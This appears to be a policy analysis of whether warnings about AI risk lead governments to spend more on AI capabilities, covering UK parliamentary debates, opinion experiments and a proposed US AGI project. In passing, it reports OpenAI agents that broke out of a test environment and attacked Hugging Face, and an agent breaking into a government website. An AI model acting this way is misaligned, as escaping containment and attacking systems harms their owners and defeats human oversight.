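# Can AI safety advocacy backfire by enlarging government budgets for AI capabilities?

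## The worry, its terms and the steps it depends on

AI safety advocacy is the work of campaigners, researchers and think tanks who try to persuade governments that advanced artificial intelligence could do severe harm, up to human extinction, and that states should test it, regulate it or slow it down. The same governments also fund AI by buying supercomputers, signing defence contracts and investing in AI companies, and many ministers describe AI as a contest between nations. Critics of the advocacy, some of whom share its aims, argue that warning governments about what AI could do also gives them a reason to spend more on building it. If they are right, a campaign for safer AI could lead to more powerful AI sooner, and leave the world in more danger than if there had been no campaign.

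A debate in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, on 29 January 2026 followed this pattern on a small scale. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than the best human minds. Hansard (2026) records that he thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for its support and cited a warning from the government's own AI Security Institute about an irreversible loss of control over advanced systems. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* also argued, for a wider audience, that the UK should lead a pause. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, began with the "transformative potential" of advanced AI for the UK, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The Church Times reported that she agreed AI must stay secure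 and controllable, then spoke of Britain's ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying it, and added: "This is the way that will keep us safest of all."

Hunt had asked for a halt, but the reply made a case for leadership. Three months later Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, went further in a speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026). She promoted a £500 million programme of investment in British AI companies and, towards the end, called the idea of pausing AI a "double betrayal" that would leave the technology for other nations to exploit.

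On 28 January, the day before the Lords debate, Kendall (2026) had already told her audience in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* that Britain was "in a race for the future". The government held this position before Hunt's speech, so it would be unreasonable to attribute the £500 million to the speech. A minister who hears that AI is dangerous clearly can respond that Britain should lead. It is much harder to know whether warnings make ministers give that answer more often, or back it with more money, than they otherwise would.

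### Terms, and how a leverage figure can mislead

Sign risk is the chance that an effort meant to do good does net harm. It calls for different treatment from ordinary failure because doubling a harmful grant doubles the damage as well as wasting more money.

Strategic-risk framing means presenting advanced AI as a matter of national security or national survival. The race narrative is the narrower claim that one's country must reach advanced AI before a rival, usually China. An advocate can use the framing and reject the narrative. Hunt did so when he told the Lords that military powers could lose control of systems with embedded AI, and that no nation, including the US and China, had an interest in that outcome.

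A public capability budget is government money that makes AI systems more powerful or more widely built, whatever its stated purpose. Much of it pays for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. A public safety budget is government money for testing, securing, controlling or regulating AI. A joint package is one bill, budget or announcement that funds both.

Leverage is the public money moved per dollar (or pound) spent on advocacy. Government budgets are so much larger than campaign budgets that leverage figures can look very high. ControlAI is an example of a small campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that about three of its staff worked directly on the UK Parliament, and lists two Lords debates and an amendment to a cyber security bill among the results. These results are not yet money, but an evaluator who wants to compare campaigns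 will be tempted to credit them with government spending.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign costing £1 million brings about a joint package of £100 million, of which £90 million buys compute and £10 million pays for safety testing. Counting every pound as a gain gives leverage of 100 to 1. Now suppose that a pound of capability spending does one fifth as much harm as a pound of safety spending does good. The compute then does enough harm to cancel the good from £18 million of safety spending. The package contains only £10 million of safety spending, so the campaign has made things worse. If the same campaign had brought about a package twice as large with the same mix, both the leverage figure and the net harm would have doubled.

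The result depends on that one-fifth ratio of harm per capability dollar to good per safety dollar. The break-even ratio, at which the advocacy's net value is zero, is one ninth in this example. The result depends just as much on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the advocacy. If the government was going to buy the compute regardless and the campaign only added the testing, true leverage drops from 100 to 10, but the campaign is better because it did only good. A full formula for net value has to include both the harm ratio and the counterfactual, with estimates in place of the invented numbers.

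### The five steps

Critics often summarize the worry by saying that if you tell a government AI is powerful, it will build AI. This argument depends on five claims, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

1. Advocacy changes beliefs. Somebody with influence over public money comes to think AI more powerful, or more dangerous, than before. Experiments that randomly assign people to read different messages can test this on voters and, where researchers can recruit them, on officials. Records of who read what are weaker. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near-term arrival of superintelligence; that proves the essay reached him and leaves its effect open.

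2. Changed beliefs change budgets. Here the evidence is historical: drafts, hearing transcripts, the justifications that departments attach to their requests, and above all the order in which these appeared.

3. The added money is additional. An analyst can compare it with the spending plans that existed before the warning, or with similar countries where the warning had less reach. Private money matters too. Public spending can cause private spending to rise, which economists call crowd-in, or to fall, which they call crowd-out, and studies of past research grants and defence contracts give estimates of both.

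4. It speeds up AI. Studies that relate research spending and compute to technical progress bear on this. If chips or engineers are scarce, new public money may bid up their price and add little progress.

5. The speed-up raises risk by more than the safety gains lower it. No experiment can settle this one. The available evidence consists of formal models of races, the history of earlier weapons contests, and expert judgement.

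Recent diplomacy offers some evidence against the second step. Lawfare describes a broad shift in international AI diplomacy after the safety-focused summits in the UK in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The 2025 summit in Paris concentrated on economic opportunity, and in a later statement the G7 leaders planned for faster adoption and new AI markets and dropped most of the group's earlier language about global risks. If fear of AI were what made governments keen on it, enthusiasm and talk of danger should have risen together, but in these documents enthusiasm rose as talk of danger fell. This doesn't refute the worry, since a leader can accept the message about AI's power and ignore the message about its danger, but it suggests that governments have plenty of other reasons to want AI.

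The fifth step is contested even among people who take the risk seriously. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the US lead over China to buy time for managing risks, alongside verification technology and preparation for AI-driven disruption. People who accept that reasoning will count some capability spending as good for safety, but those who think a longer lead just provokes China will see the same spending as harmful both for advancing capabilities and for provoking a rival.

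The chain breaks if any one step fails completely, so the worry is less certain than its one-sentence version sounds. Multiplying five middling probabilities gives a small number, but that isn't enough to dismiss the worry, because the capability spending at stake could be much larger than the safety spending. A one-in-a-hundred chance of bringing about a £500 million capability programme amounts to £5 million of expected capability spending, and a small campaign may never add that much to a safety budget. The later steps are also matters of degree (how much money, how many months), so a yes-or-no probability leaves out most of what one needs to know.

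### Four routes from warning to budget

The first two steps can happen in more than one way. In the simplest, the warning works as an advertisement. Landau-Taylor (2025) makes this case most fully in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, arguing that people who feared superintelligence spent two decades persuading others that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and that some of those others then set out to build it. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, donated to the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on AI catastrophe, and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor expects legislators to react as the entrepreneurs did, because for a hundred years the US government has responded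 to each important new technology by driving its development for military purposes.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that this has already happened. He writes that the warnings gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and helped convince the White House that these models were critical to the nation's survival. This is his interpretation of events, and he qualifies part of it with "perhaps". He cites no document in which an official gives the warnings as a reason.

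The story about the founders is well documented, but it's the least useful part for understanding budgets. An entrepreneur has to persuade only a few investors, while a minister has to get past a finance ministry, rival departments and a legislature, where most people have never heard of Yudkowsky. Part of Landau-Taylor's own account also weakens his argument. He says he raised the "arms race" objection with leading figures in the movement in 2013, and that they conceded it was plausible. But he admits that people then imagined a race against credible foreign projects, and that what arrived was competition for profit between American companies. By his account, more than a decade of warnings sped up firms without producing the state project that the theory predicted.

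A second route is fear of a rival. A listener who believes that AI is powerful and that somebody else will get it comes to see the danger as AI in a rival's hands. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this view took hold in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. Three ideas became popular: that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Safety researchers had worried about the first two for years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined all three in a widely read 2024 essay that called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. In the same year, a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI. Asked in an interview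 about a pause, Vance said he did not know, and wondered whether China would pause as well.

How much of this the advocates caused is a separate question. Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That plan would have alarmed Washington even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence. The warnings may have added the idea that one side can win the race permanently, which seems to justify almost any budget, whereas competition over a useful general technology can go on indefinitely at moderate cost.

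*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, complicates the second route. It argues that the arms-race label shapes budgets and military planning and helps to produce the competition it describes. It also distinguishes races over enabling resources such as chips and talent, races over deployable weapons, and races that governments present as necessary for national or regime survival, but argues that this last kind can create incentives to cooperate. If so, the most extreme strategic-risk framing could be the least harmful. The argument rests on historical comparison, and nobody has yet measured the effect in money.

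The third route doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs. Some legislators want compute, others want testing, and a joint package gets both groups' votes. Officials also pair the two out of habit. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a week before the Hunt debate, a peer asked about the UK's preparedness for AI, and the minister's answer covered expanding domestic compute, backing start-ups and founding the AI Security Institute. Outside government, the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to a parliamentary committee begins with seizing the opportunities of AI and managing its risks, then proposes A$200 million a year for ten years for national high-performance computing. The effect of a joint package depends on whether the compute funding would have passed without safety advocates' support. If it would have, they gained testing money without adding to capability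 spending. If not, they secured a small safety budget by helping to pass a large capability budget.

In the fourth route, firms borrow the language of danger to win contracts. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. Palantir, a data-analysis and defence contractor, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, both pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, arguing that China was a threat. The Pentagon's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in those years Scale won a $249 million deal and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, also finds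 that companies and security officials use the race with China to resist regulation, and that state support for large-scale AI development has grown quickly at the same time.

None of those figures isolates the effect of the lobbying. Responsible Statecraft describes the motives as a wish for profit and a sincere belief in American military superiority, often in the same person. These firms warned about China, not the loss of control that safety advocates fear, so they would have had a pitch without the safety movement. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) connects safety advocacy to defence more closely. It accuses both AI laboratories and safety-focused organisations of using a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to argue for looser limits on the harm that society should tolerate from AI systems, including in defence. The paper is about risk standards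 rather than spending, but a defence ministry with looser standards can buy systems that it would otherwise have to turn down.

### The opposite route

A warning can also have its intended effect. Several speakers in the Lords debate rejected a moratorium as impractical but asked for other measures. Lord Tarassenko, who thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, wanted the government to consult on regulating general AI and to consider giving the AI Security Institute legal power to make companies open their models for testing. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted companies to report what they were doing with AI and submit to audit. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. By October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was promising to explore strengthening parts of the bill, while the Institute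 tested the latest models, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. He cited an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website as one reason for concern, so the incident may have influenced him more than any campaign did.

Even the Vance example can also be read as evidence against the worry. Defenders of *AI 2027* point out that Washington already wanted to beat China at every new technology, and that a vice president who treats a pause as an open question has moved some way from that position. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, now proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, with more transparency from the laboratories and power spread over more companies and countries. It is harder to draw a plan for a national sprint from this later essay than from *AI 2027*.

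Bipartisanship offers little protection against the risk that AI safety advocacy will increase government spending on AI capabilities. The race narrative survived the change from President Biden to President Trump, though the two administrations drew different policies from it. Some advocates still see no problem. In the discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant called bipartisan advocacy harmless and told the others not to worry that it would backfire. That exchange was about a presidential order on AI, and the worry seems to have been that acting without the other party would make later laws harder to pass.

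Both directions can show up in a single speech. In the April address, Kendall called a pause a betrayal, but also praised the AI Security Institute for verifying that a new model from Anthropic could find unknown software vulnerabilities, and promised that the UK and its partners would publish best practice on evaluating AI models. Quoting either half alone would misrepresent how the British government responds to warnings about AI risk, so one has to add up the money it spends.

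### Which budget does it belong to?

Adding up the spending means classifying each item, and under the definitions above what counts is the item's effect, not its label. Kendall's Sovereign AI programme is an easy case. It offers start-ups free time on the UK's largest supercomputers, so it is capability spending even though she presented it as a matter of national resilience. Other items are harder to classify.

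Compute that a government buys and reserves for safety researchers is safety spending while the reservation holds. But the machines may outlast the programme, and a later minister can easily reassign them. Some of the research will also make models more useful, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier both to control and to sell. A reasonable rule is to count the purchase as safety spending in proportion to the hours that safety researchers actually use, and to count the rest as capability spending.

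A testing institute that also serves defence raises a different difficulty, because the same finding can have two uses. When the UK's institute confirms that a model can discover new vulnerabilities, network defenders can use the finding to decide what to patch, and a military buyer can use it to choose a model for an attack. The testing still belongs in the safety budget, because the state learns what a system can do without making it stronger. Work to adapt a model for military use belongs in the capabilities budget because it makes the model stronger. If the institute's accounts don't separate testing from adaptation, its safety spending should be given as a range.

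Public spending on a secure data centre could count almost entirely as safety spending or almost entirely as capability spending, depending on what would have been built without it. If a company was going to build the centre anyway and the state pays only for guards, hardened networks and protection against model theft, all of the public money is safety spending. If the state finances the centre because of security arguments, and nobody would otherwise have built it, the buildings, chips and power supply are capability spending and only the protective fittings count as safety.

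Some programmes can't be classified as safety or capabilities spending until the grants have been paid. The Sovereign AI Fund, a British grant scheme, offers between £1 million and £9 million per project. Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall talks up work with ‘middle power nations’ on sovereign tech* lists the fund's focus areas, which include efficient computing, new AI laboratories, health, and AI "trust, integrity and assurance", and notes that firms relevant to defence can also apply. It would be wrong to count the whole fund as either a win for safety or a harm, and the split can be worked out only from the list of grants.

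## Experiments on how race and risk messages change opinion

The first of the five steps from a warning to a more dangerous world, where advocacy changes beliefs, is the easiest to test, but the evidence is patchy. Campaigners usually test whether messages about AI danger raise support for regulation, and pollsters who ask about military AI or national leadership usually show people no message first. To test how warnings affect support for spending, researchers need to show people a randomly assigned message about danger and then ask them about public money. The closest published example dates from 2018.

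### An arms-race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), political scientists at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the US and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group, made up of a quarter of the sample, read nothing more, while the rest each read one of three further messages.

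The nationalist message argued that the US government should invest far more in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project. The war-risks message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not understand or control, and cause catastrophic accidents. It ended with Elon Musk's claim that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity message repeated the warning about accidents word for word, and ended with Stephen Hawking's statement that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but could also do good if properly managed.

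All respondents then rated two statements, in random order, from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (+2). One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. Its examples included more research funding for the military and universities, so it is close to a question about government budgets for AI capabilities. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

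| Message read after the arms-race passage | Agree: invest more in military AI | Disagree: invest more in military AI | Average on investment (−2 to +2) | Agree: cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.4% | 13.8% | 0.62 | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 0.54 | 45.9% |
| War risks | 46.1% | 19.8% | 0.43 | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 0.61 | 51.2% |

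The percentages come from the published answers. The averages are calculated from them and leave out people who answered "don't know".

Only the war-risks message had a clear effect, and it lowered support for military investment. The web version of the chapter, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reports a 27% fall. Agreement fell by about three percentage points and disagreement rose by about six. The average response fell by about 0.2 on a scale that spans four points. This is about 30% of the control group's average, which was already near zero. The published 27% is probably also a relative change, calculated with slightly different adjustments. Zhang and Dafoe's summary gives a better sense of the effect's size when it says the message "slightly decreases" support.

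Even this small effect is uncertain. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and at the usual threshold of statistical significance, at least one of the six will look real by luck roughly a quarter of the time. Two of the messages also had different results despite containing the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents, which is odd. If the effect is real, the most likely explanation is that the two messages ended with different quotations. Musk blamed competition between nations, which gives readers a reason to oppose more military spending. Hawking blamed the technology and added that good management could make it beneficial, so readers could agree with him and still want the American military to have more of it.

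The results that showed no effect are weak evidence too. With about 500 people in each group, chance can shift the gap in agreement between two groups by about six percentage points in either direction, so Hawking's warning could have raised or lowered support for military AI by several points without the survey detecting it.

All four groups first read a passage about an arms race, which is a bigger problem for the question of whether advocacy backfires. Without a group that hadn't read it, the study cannot show how the claim that a race has begun affects opinion. That claim could have raised support for military AI by ten points in every group without changing the differences between them. The nationalist message had no additional effect, but participants had already read that China was spending billions, and the statement on investment mentioned falling behind China again. This result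 therefore doesn't show that race narratives are ineffective.

Across the whole sample, support for cooperation with China was almost unrelated to support for more military AI, with a correlation of −0.05. Among those who had read the war-risks message, the correlation was −0.12, still close to zero. Most people did not treat the two policies as alternatives, so a politician who offers both need not expect supporters of one to object to the other.

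### What happens when a poll mentions a rival

A 2025 poll by Gallup and the non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project is the usual evidence that having a rival changes people's opinions. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When the question supposed that other nations had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* adds that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, and that 3,128 adults took part between 25 April and 5 May. The Axios headline names China, but Vigers and Lall describe the question as being about other nations in general.

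A 14-point rise is several times larger than anything in the 2018 experiment, but the two numbers measure different things. Gallup seems to have put both questions to the same people, and neither account mentions randomising the order. People who had just answered the plain question may have taken the second as a hint that they should change their answer. Many respondents may also have thought "no, unless others do it" all along, in which case the poll revealed their existing opinion rather than changing it. To measure persuasion, Gallup would have had to ask one random half of the sample the plain question and the other half the question that mentioned a rival. Gallup also asked people to suppose that other countries already had the weapons, which is a stronger premise than most race narratives use.

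ITIF (2026), a survey by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, found about the same support for research on AI-controlled weapons whether or not the question mentioned an enemy. In the first question, 21% of respondents wanted the US to develop and deploy such weapons, and another 49% chose research without deployment, so 70% supported research of some kind. In the second, 71% agreed that the country should research and develop them to defend against enemies who might use them. The gap between 21% and 71% looks even larger than the previous jump, but it mainly reflects whether the weapons are deployed. Support for research matters for budgets because research costs public money and advances the technology even if the weapons are never used.

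Neither poll included a question about how much to spend or a warning about loss of control. The polls suggest that a rival can make people more willing to accept military AI, but they don't show whether a warning about AI itself has the same effect.

### Wanting to lead and wanting to be safe

Support for American leadership in AI is broad, but how strong it appears depends on how pollsters ask. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 adults rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found that 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Pew's lower figure does not mean that enthusiasm has fallen, because its "somewhat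 important" group would probably have chosen a number in the middle or upper part of RAND's scale.

Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the US was. So one part of a race narrative, the belief that the rival may be winning, is already common. The desire to lead is more partisan, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats rating US leadership in AI as extremely or very important.

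RAND's survey helps separate the attraction of AI from fear of China. After controlling for sex, education and age, RAND found that people who said they knew more about AI applications rated American leadership as more important but were not meaningfully more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND interprets this to mean that the desire to lead comes largely from the opportunities people see in the technology, while the worry comes from their general view of China. If so, a campaign that makes AI seem more powerful could increase the desire to lead without mentioning China, which is the advertisement route to larger budgets. But the survey compares different people at one time, so the link may exist because people who already cared about technology were quicker to learn about AI.

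When polls ask people to choose between AI leadership and safety, most usually choose safety. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that, in the same Gallup survey that asked about weapons, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey that posed the trade-off more starkly. A majority of voters still chose stricter rules, even if America might lose its lead. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, found that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation but still favoured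 all five regulatory proposals. Majorities in both parties also backed an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

These results are encouraging for safety advocates who want rules, but they don't settle whether advocacy enlarges budgets for AI capabilities. If 80% of Gallup's sample wanted safety rules even if they slowed progress, and 53% would support AI weapons once other nations had them, then at least 33% held both views. A government can satisfy these people by setting up a regulator and also funding a weapons programme.

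### When worry goes with support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that fear of AI holds back military spending. The study asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of these uses, contrary to the prediction the researchers had registered in advance.

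Each additional point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI, or a difference of about 0.6 points between people at the bottom and top of the scale. Perceived benefits had a much stronger link, at 0.45 points of support per point, and hawkish views on military force were in between, at 0.17. Perceived risk was linked to more support even for the autonomous weapon, the use that people in every country liked least.

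Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. Some people may worry about AI because they think it is powerful, expect other states to use it, and conclude that their own military must use it too. This is the fear-of-a-rival route in individual voters. Alternatively, a high risk score may partly reflect a belief that AI is important, whether for good or ill. The researchers say their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

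The result could also come from how people answer surveys. Most of the questions used similar seven-point scales, and some people tend to pick high numbers whatever the question is, which would produce weak positive links between unrelated answers. Another result from the same survey fits this explanation: people with more confidence in the international order were also more supportive of military AI, again by 0.10 points and again contrary to the researchers' prediction.

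The model also holds constant people's views on benefits, military force and the morality of lethal autonomy when it estimates the link between risk and support. Worry about AI could turn into opposition partly by leading people to object morally to autonomous weapons, so holding that objection constant removes part of the effect an advocate would hope for.

The risk scale also combines four different worries: job losses, AI decision-making that takes control over people's lives, manipulation of voters, and existential threats to humanity. Somebody who feared only unemployment would get a middling score, so the survey cannot isolate the worry that safety advocates most want to spread.

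In a seven-country survey of 14,239 people, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that those who see AI as high-risk are more supportive of regulating it. Together with the nine-country result, this suggests that the same worried person may want both more regulation and more military AI, although the two surveys questioned different people and neither asked about both. Neither survey tested the effect of making people more worried, so a campaign that did so might not increase their support for either.

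### Extinction messages and public money

Recent experiments on extinction and loss-of-control messages have not measured support for spending. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested themes on 1,063 people to see which could mobilise them. Risks to jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests several reasons, including reluctance to think about death and difficulty in grasping exponential growth. If extinction messages barely move the public, they are less likely to create public demand for a national AI project, but also less likely to win public support for safety. The result is weak evidence about ministers and their advisers, who may respond to arguments about national survival that do not move most voters.

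Campaigners have since tried to make the danger more concrete. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the message-testing firm ran in July and August 2026, in which participants recorded their reactions as they listened. The most effective story began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Engagious found that this story worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It measured success by support for safety guardrails, so a participant who also wanted the government to build and control its own AI would still have counted as a success.

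One experiment did measure support for public spending, though its messages were about the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, assigned 2,142 Americans to read positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental effects. The positive accounts increased support for government subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology and reduced support for regulation. This agrees with the nine-country survey, where perceived benefits were by far the strongest predictor of support for military AI. Both results suggest that the part of a warning most likely to increase public spending is its description of how much AI could achieve.

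Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to receive a warning about extinction or loss of control and then measures whether they want the government to spend more on AI. The closest is the 2018 study, which quoted Hawking, but the quotation followed a passage about an arms race. The central backfire claim, that a warning alone makes people want their government to build more AI, therefore has no direct experimental test.

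### Emails to legislators and messages from Congress

Experiments on the people who write budgets are more valuable than experiments on voters, but much rarer. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The six versions of the email combined three types of content (a story, expert information or, as the control, basic background on the think tank) with two framings of AI (technological competition or ethics). The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar for legislators.

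Compared with the control emails, which gave background information, emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% in relative terms and emails with stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat stories and expert information as equally effective. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did offices in states with less experience of AI policy.

In Schiff and Schiff's account of the experiment for a London School of Economics blog, the competition story was about growing rivalry between the US and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators engaged equally with both stories, whatever their party. Advocates therefore don't seem to need a race narrative to get an official's attention, and those who use one may risk a backfire without gaining any extra attention. However,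 the experiment didn't test warnings about human extinction, which is very different from a wrongful arrest.

Clicks also don't measure what readers concluded. A legislator who opened the story about China might then have supported a state computing centre, a rule on data exports, or nothing at all. Staff may have made some of the clicks. And states have far smaller AI budgets than the federal government and no responsibility for national defence, so these officials could do little about an arms race even if they believed in one.

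Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, provides observational evidence at the federal level. He collected about five million Twitter messages on AI from the public, as well as those from Congress between January 2017 and January 2021. He sorted them by whether they discussed AI's economic, geopolitical or ethical side, then used time-series models to test whether changes in the public's messages came before changes in Congress's. The models account for each series' own past, so a steady rise in messages about AI from both groups does not by itself count as influence.

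Public attention to AI led attention in Congress, but when attention was separated by frame, the public influenced Congress only when it discussed the economics of AI. Public discussion of ethics did not draw Congress towards ethics, and public discussion of geopolitics had no comparable effect. This fits poorly with any simple theory in which campaigners frighten the public and the public then pushes Congress into an arms race, and equally poorly with the hope that public concern about harm will push Congress towards safety.

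The race narrative may still have influenced Washington in those years. Members of Congress could have picked it up from defence officials, companies or one another rather than from Twitter users. The public raising a topic first also doesn't prove that it influenced Congress, since a news story may reach the public a few days before it reaches a member's press office. The period also ended almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had an opinion about advanced AI. Public fear may have more influence now that candidates in the 2026 elections have to answer questions about it.

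### From opinions to appropriations

In most of these surveys, people could support military AI or American leadership without giving anything up. Legislators who appropriate money have to consider the cost and what else the money could fund. Somebody who "somewhat agrees" that the US should invest more in military AI might change their mind on learning that it would cost $10 billion, or that the money would come out of health care. When polls have included a trade-off, it has mostly been slower progress or a lost lead, so the results give some evidence about attitudes to regulation but very little about the size of the budget people would support.

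How much people care about AI matters as much as which way their opinions move. A shift of three percentage points among people who seldom think about AI gives a committee chair no reason to change a spending bill. The broad support for American leadership probably matters more because it makes it politically safer for legislators who already want a large AI programme to vote for one. That support existed before most of the current warnings, so an evaluator should be slow to attribute it to them. The 2018 experiment measured opinion within minutes of a single message, so it doesn't show whether the effects would last through the months a budget takes to pass, with lobbyists and officials arguing throughout.

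Attitude research can still constrain the estimates used to calculate net value. The only message about AI danger with a clear effect in an experiment reduced support for military AI, so there is no basis for assuming that every such message increases it. The chance of backfire should not be set at zero either, given the nine-country result and the sensitivity of opinion to a rival. In these data, the least risky message presents the competition itself as the danger, and the riskiest dwells on how powerful AI will be and who else might have it. That ranking rests on one small effect from 2018 and several correlations, so it should shift an estimate only slightly.

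A better experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning about loss of control, a message that China is ahead, both, or neither. Everyone would then divide a fixed sum among compute, military AI, safety testing and unrelated public services. To reliably detect a change of three percentage points in a yes-or-no answer, the survey would need about 4,400 people in each group, roughly nine times as many per group as Zhang and Dafoe had.

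The obvious next step in research on legislators is to track what their offices do after receiving an email, beyond whether they click on it. Because Schiff and Schiff assigned their emails at random, a researcher with the list of recipients could compare the AI bills and spending amendments that each group of offices later sponsored. The effect of one email would probably be too small to detect, but a think tank that chose at random which offices to brief over a year might learn whether its warnings were followed by funding, and what that funding was for.

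## Case evidence on the proposed government AGI project and chip export controls

Experiments can show whether a message changes opinions, but finding out whether it changes budgets requires looking at decisions governments have faced. The best-known case began on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, called for a government project to build AGI. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists the proposal first among its 32 recommendations. Congress created the commission in 2000, and party leaders in both chambers appoint its twelve members, who approved the report unanimously.

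### The proposal and its evidence on China

The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but added that it would surpass the best human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the top priority in the US system for defence orders. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball explained that this rating would give the government priority over other buyers for chips, data-centre capacity and electrical transformers, but would not let officials seize private assets.

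The proposal asks for no safety testing and no research on keeping an AGI system under control, so it is a pure case of public funding for AI capabilities. The commissioners did address safety in other areas. They asked for an investigation of safety certificates on consumer products and medical devices from China, and in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) warned about toxic paint on imported baby toys.

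The commission did not say how much the project would cost. Ball thought the commitment could conceivably reach hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2025, commissioner Michael Kuiken put it at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, according to The Washington Times (2025). Kuiken's upper figure is only 6% of the $500 billion that companies announced in January 2025 for Stargate, a private data-centre venture.

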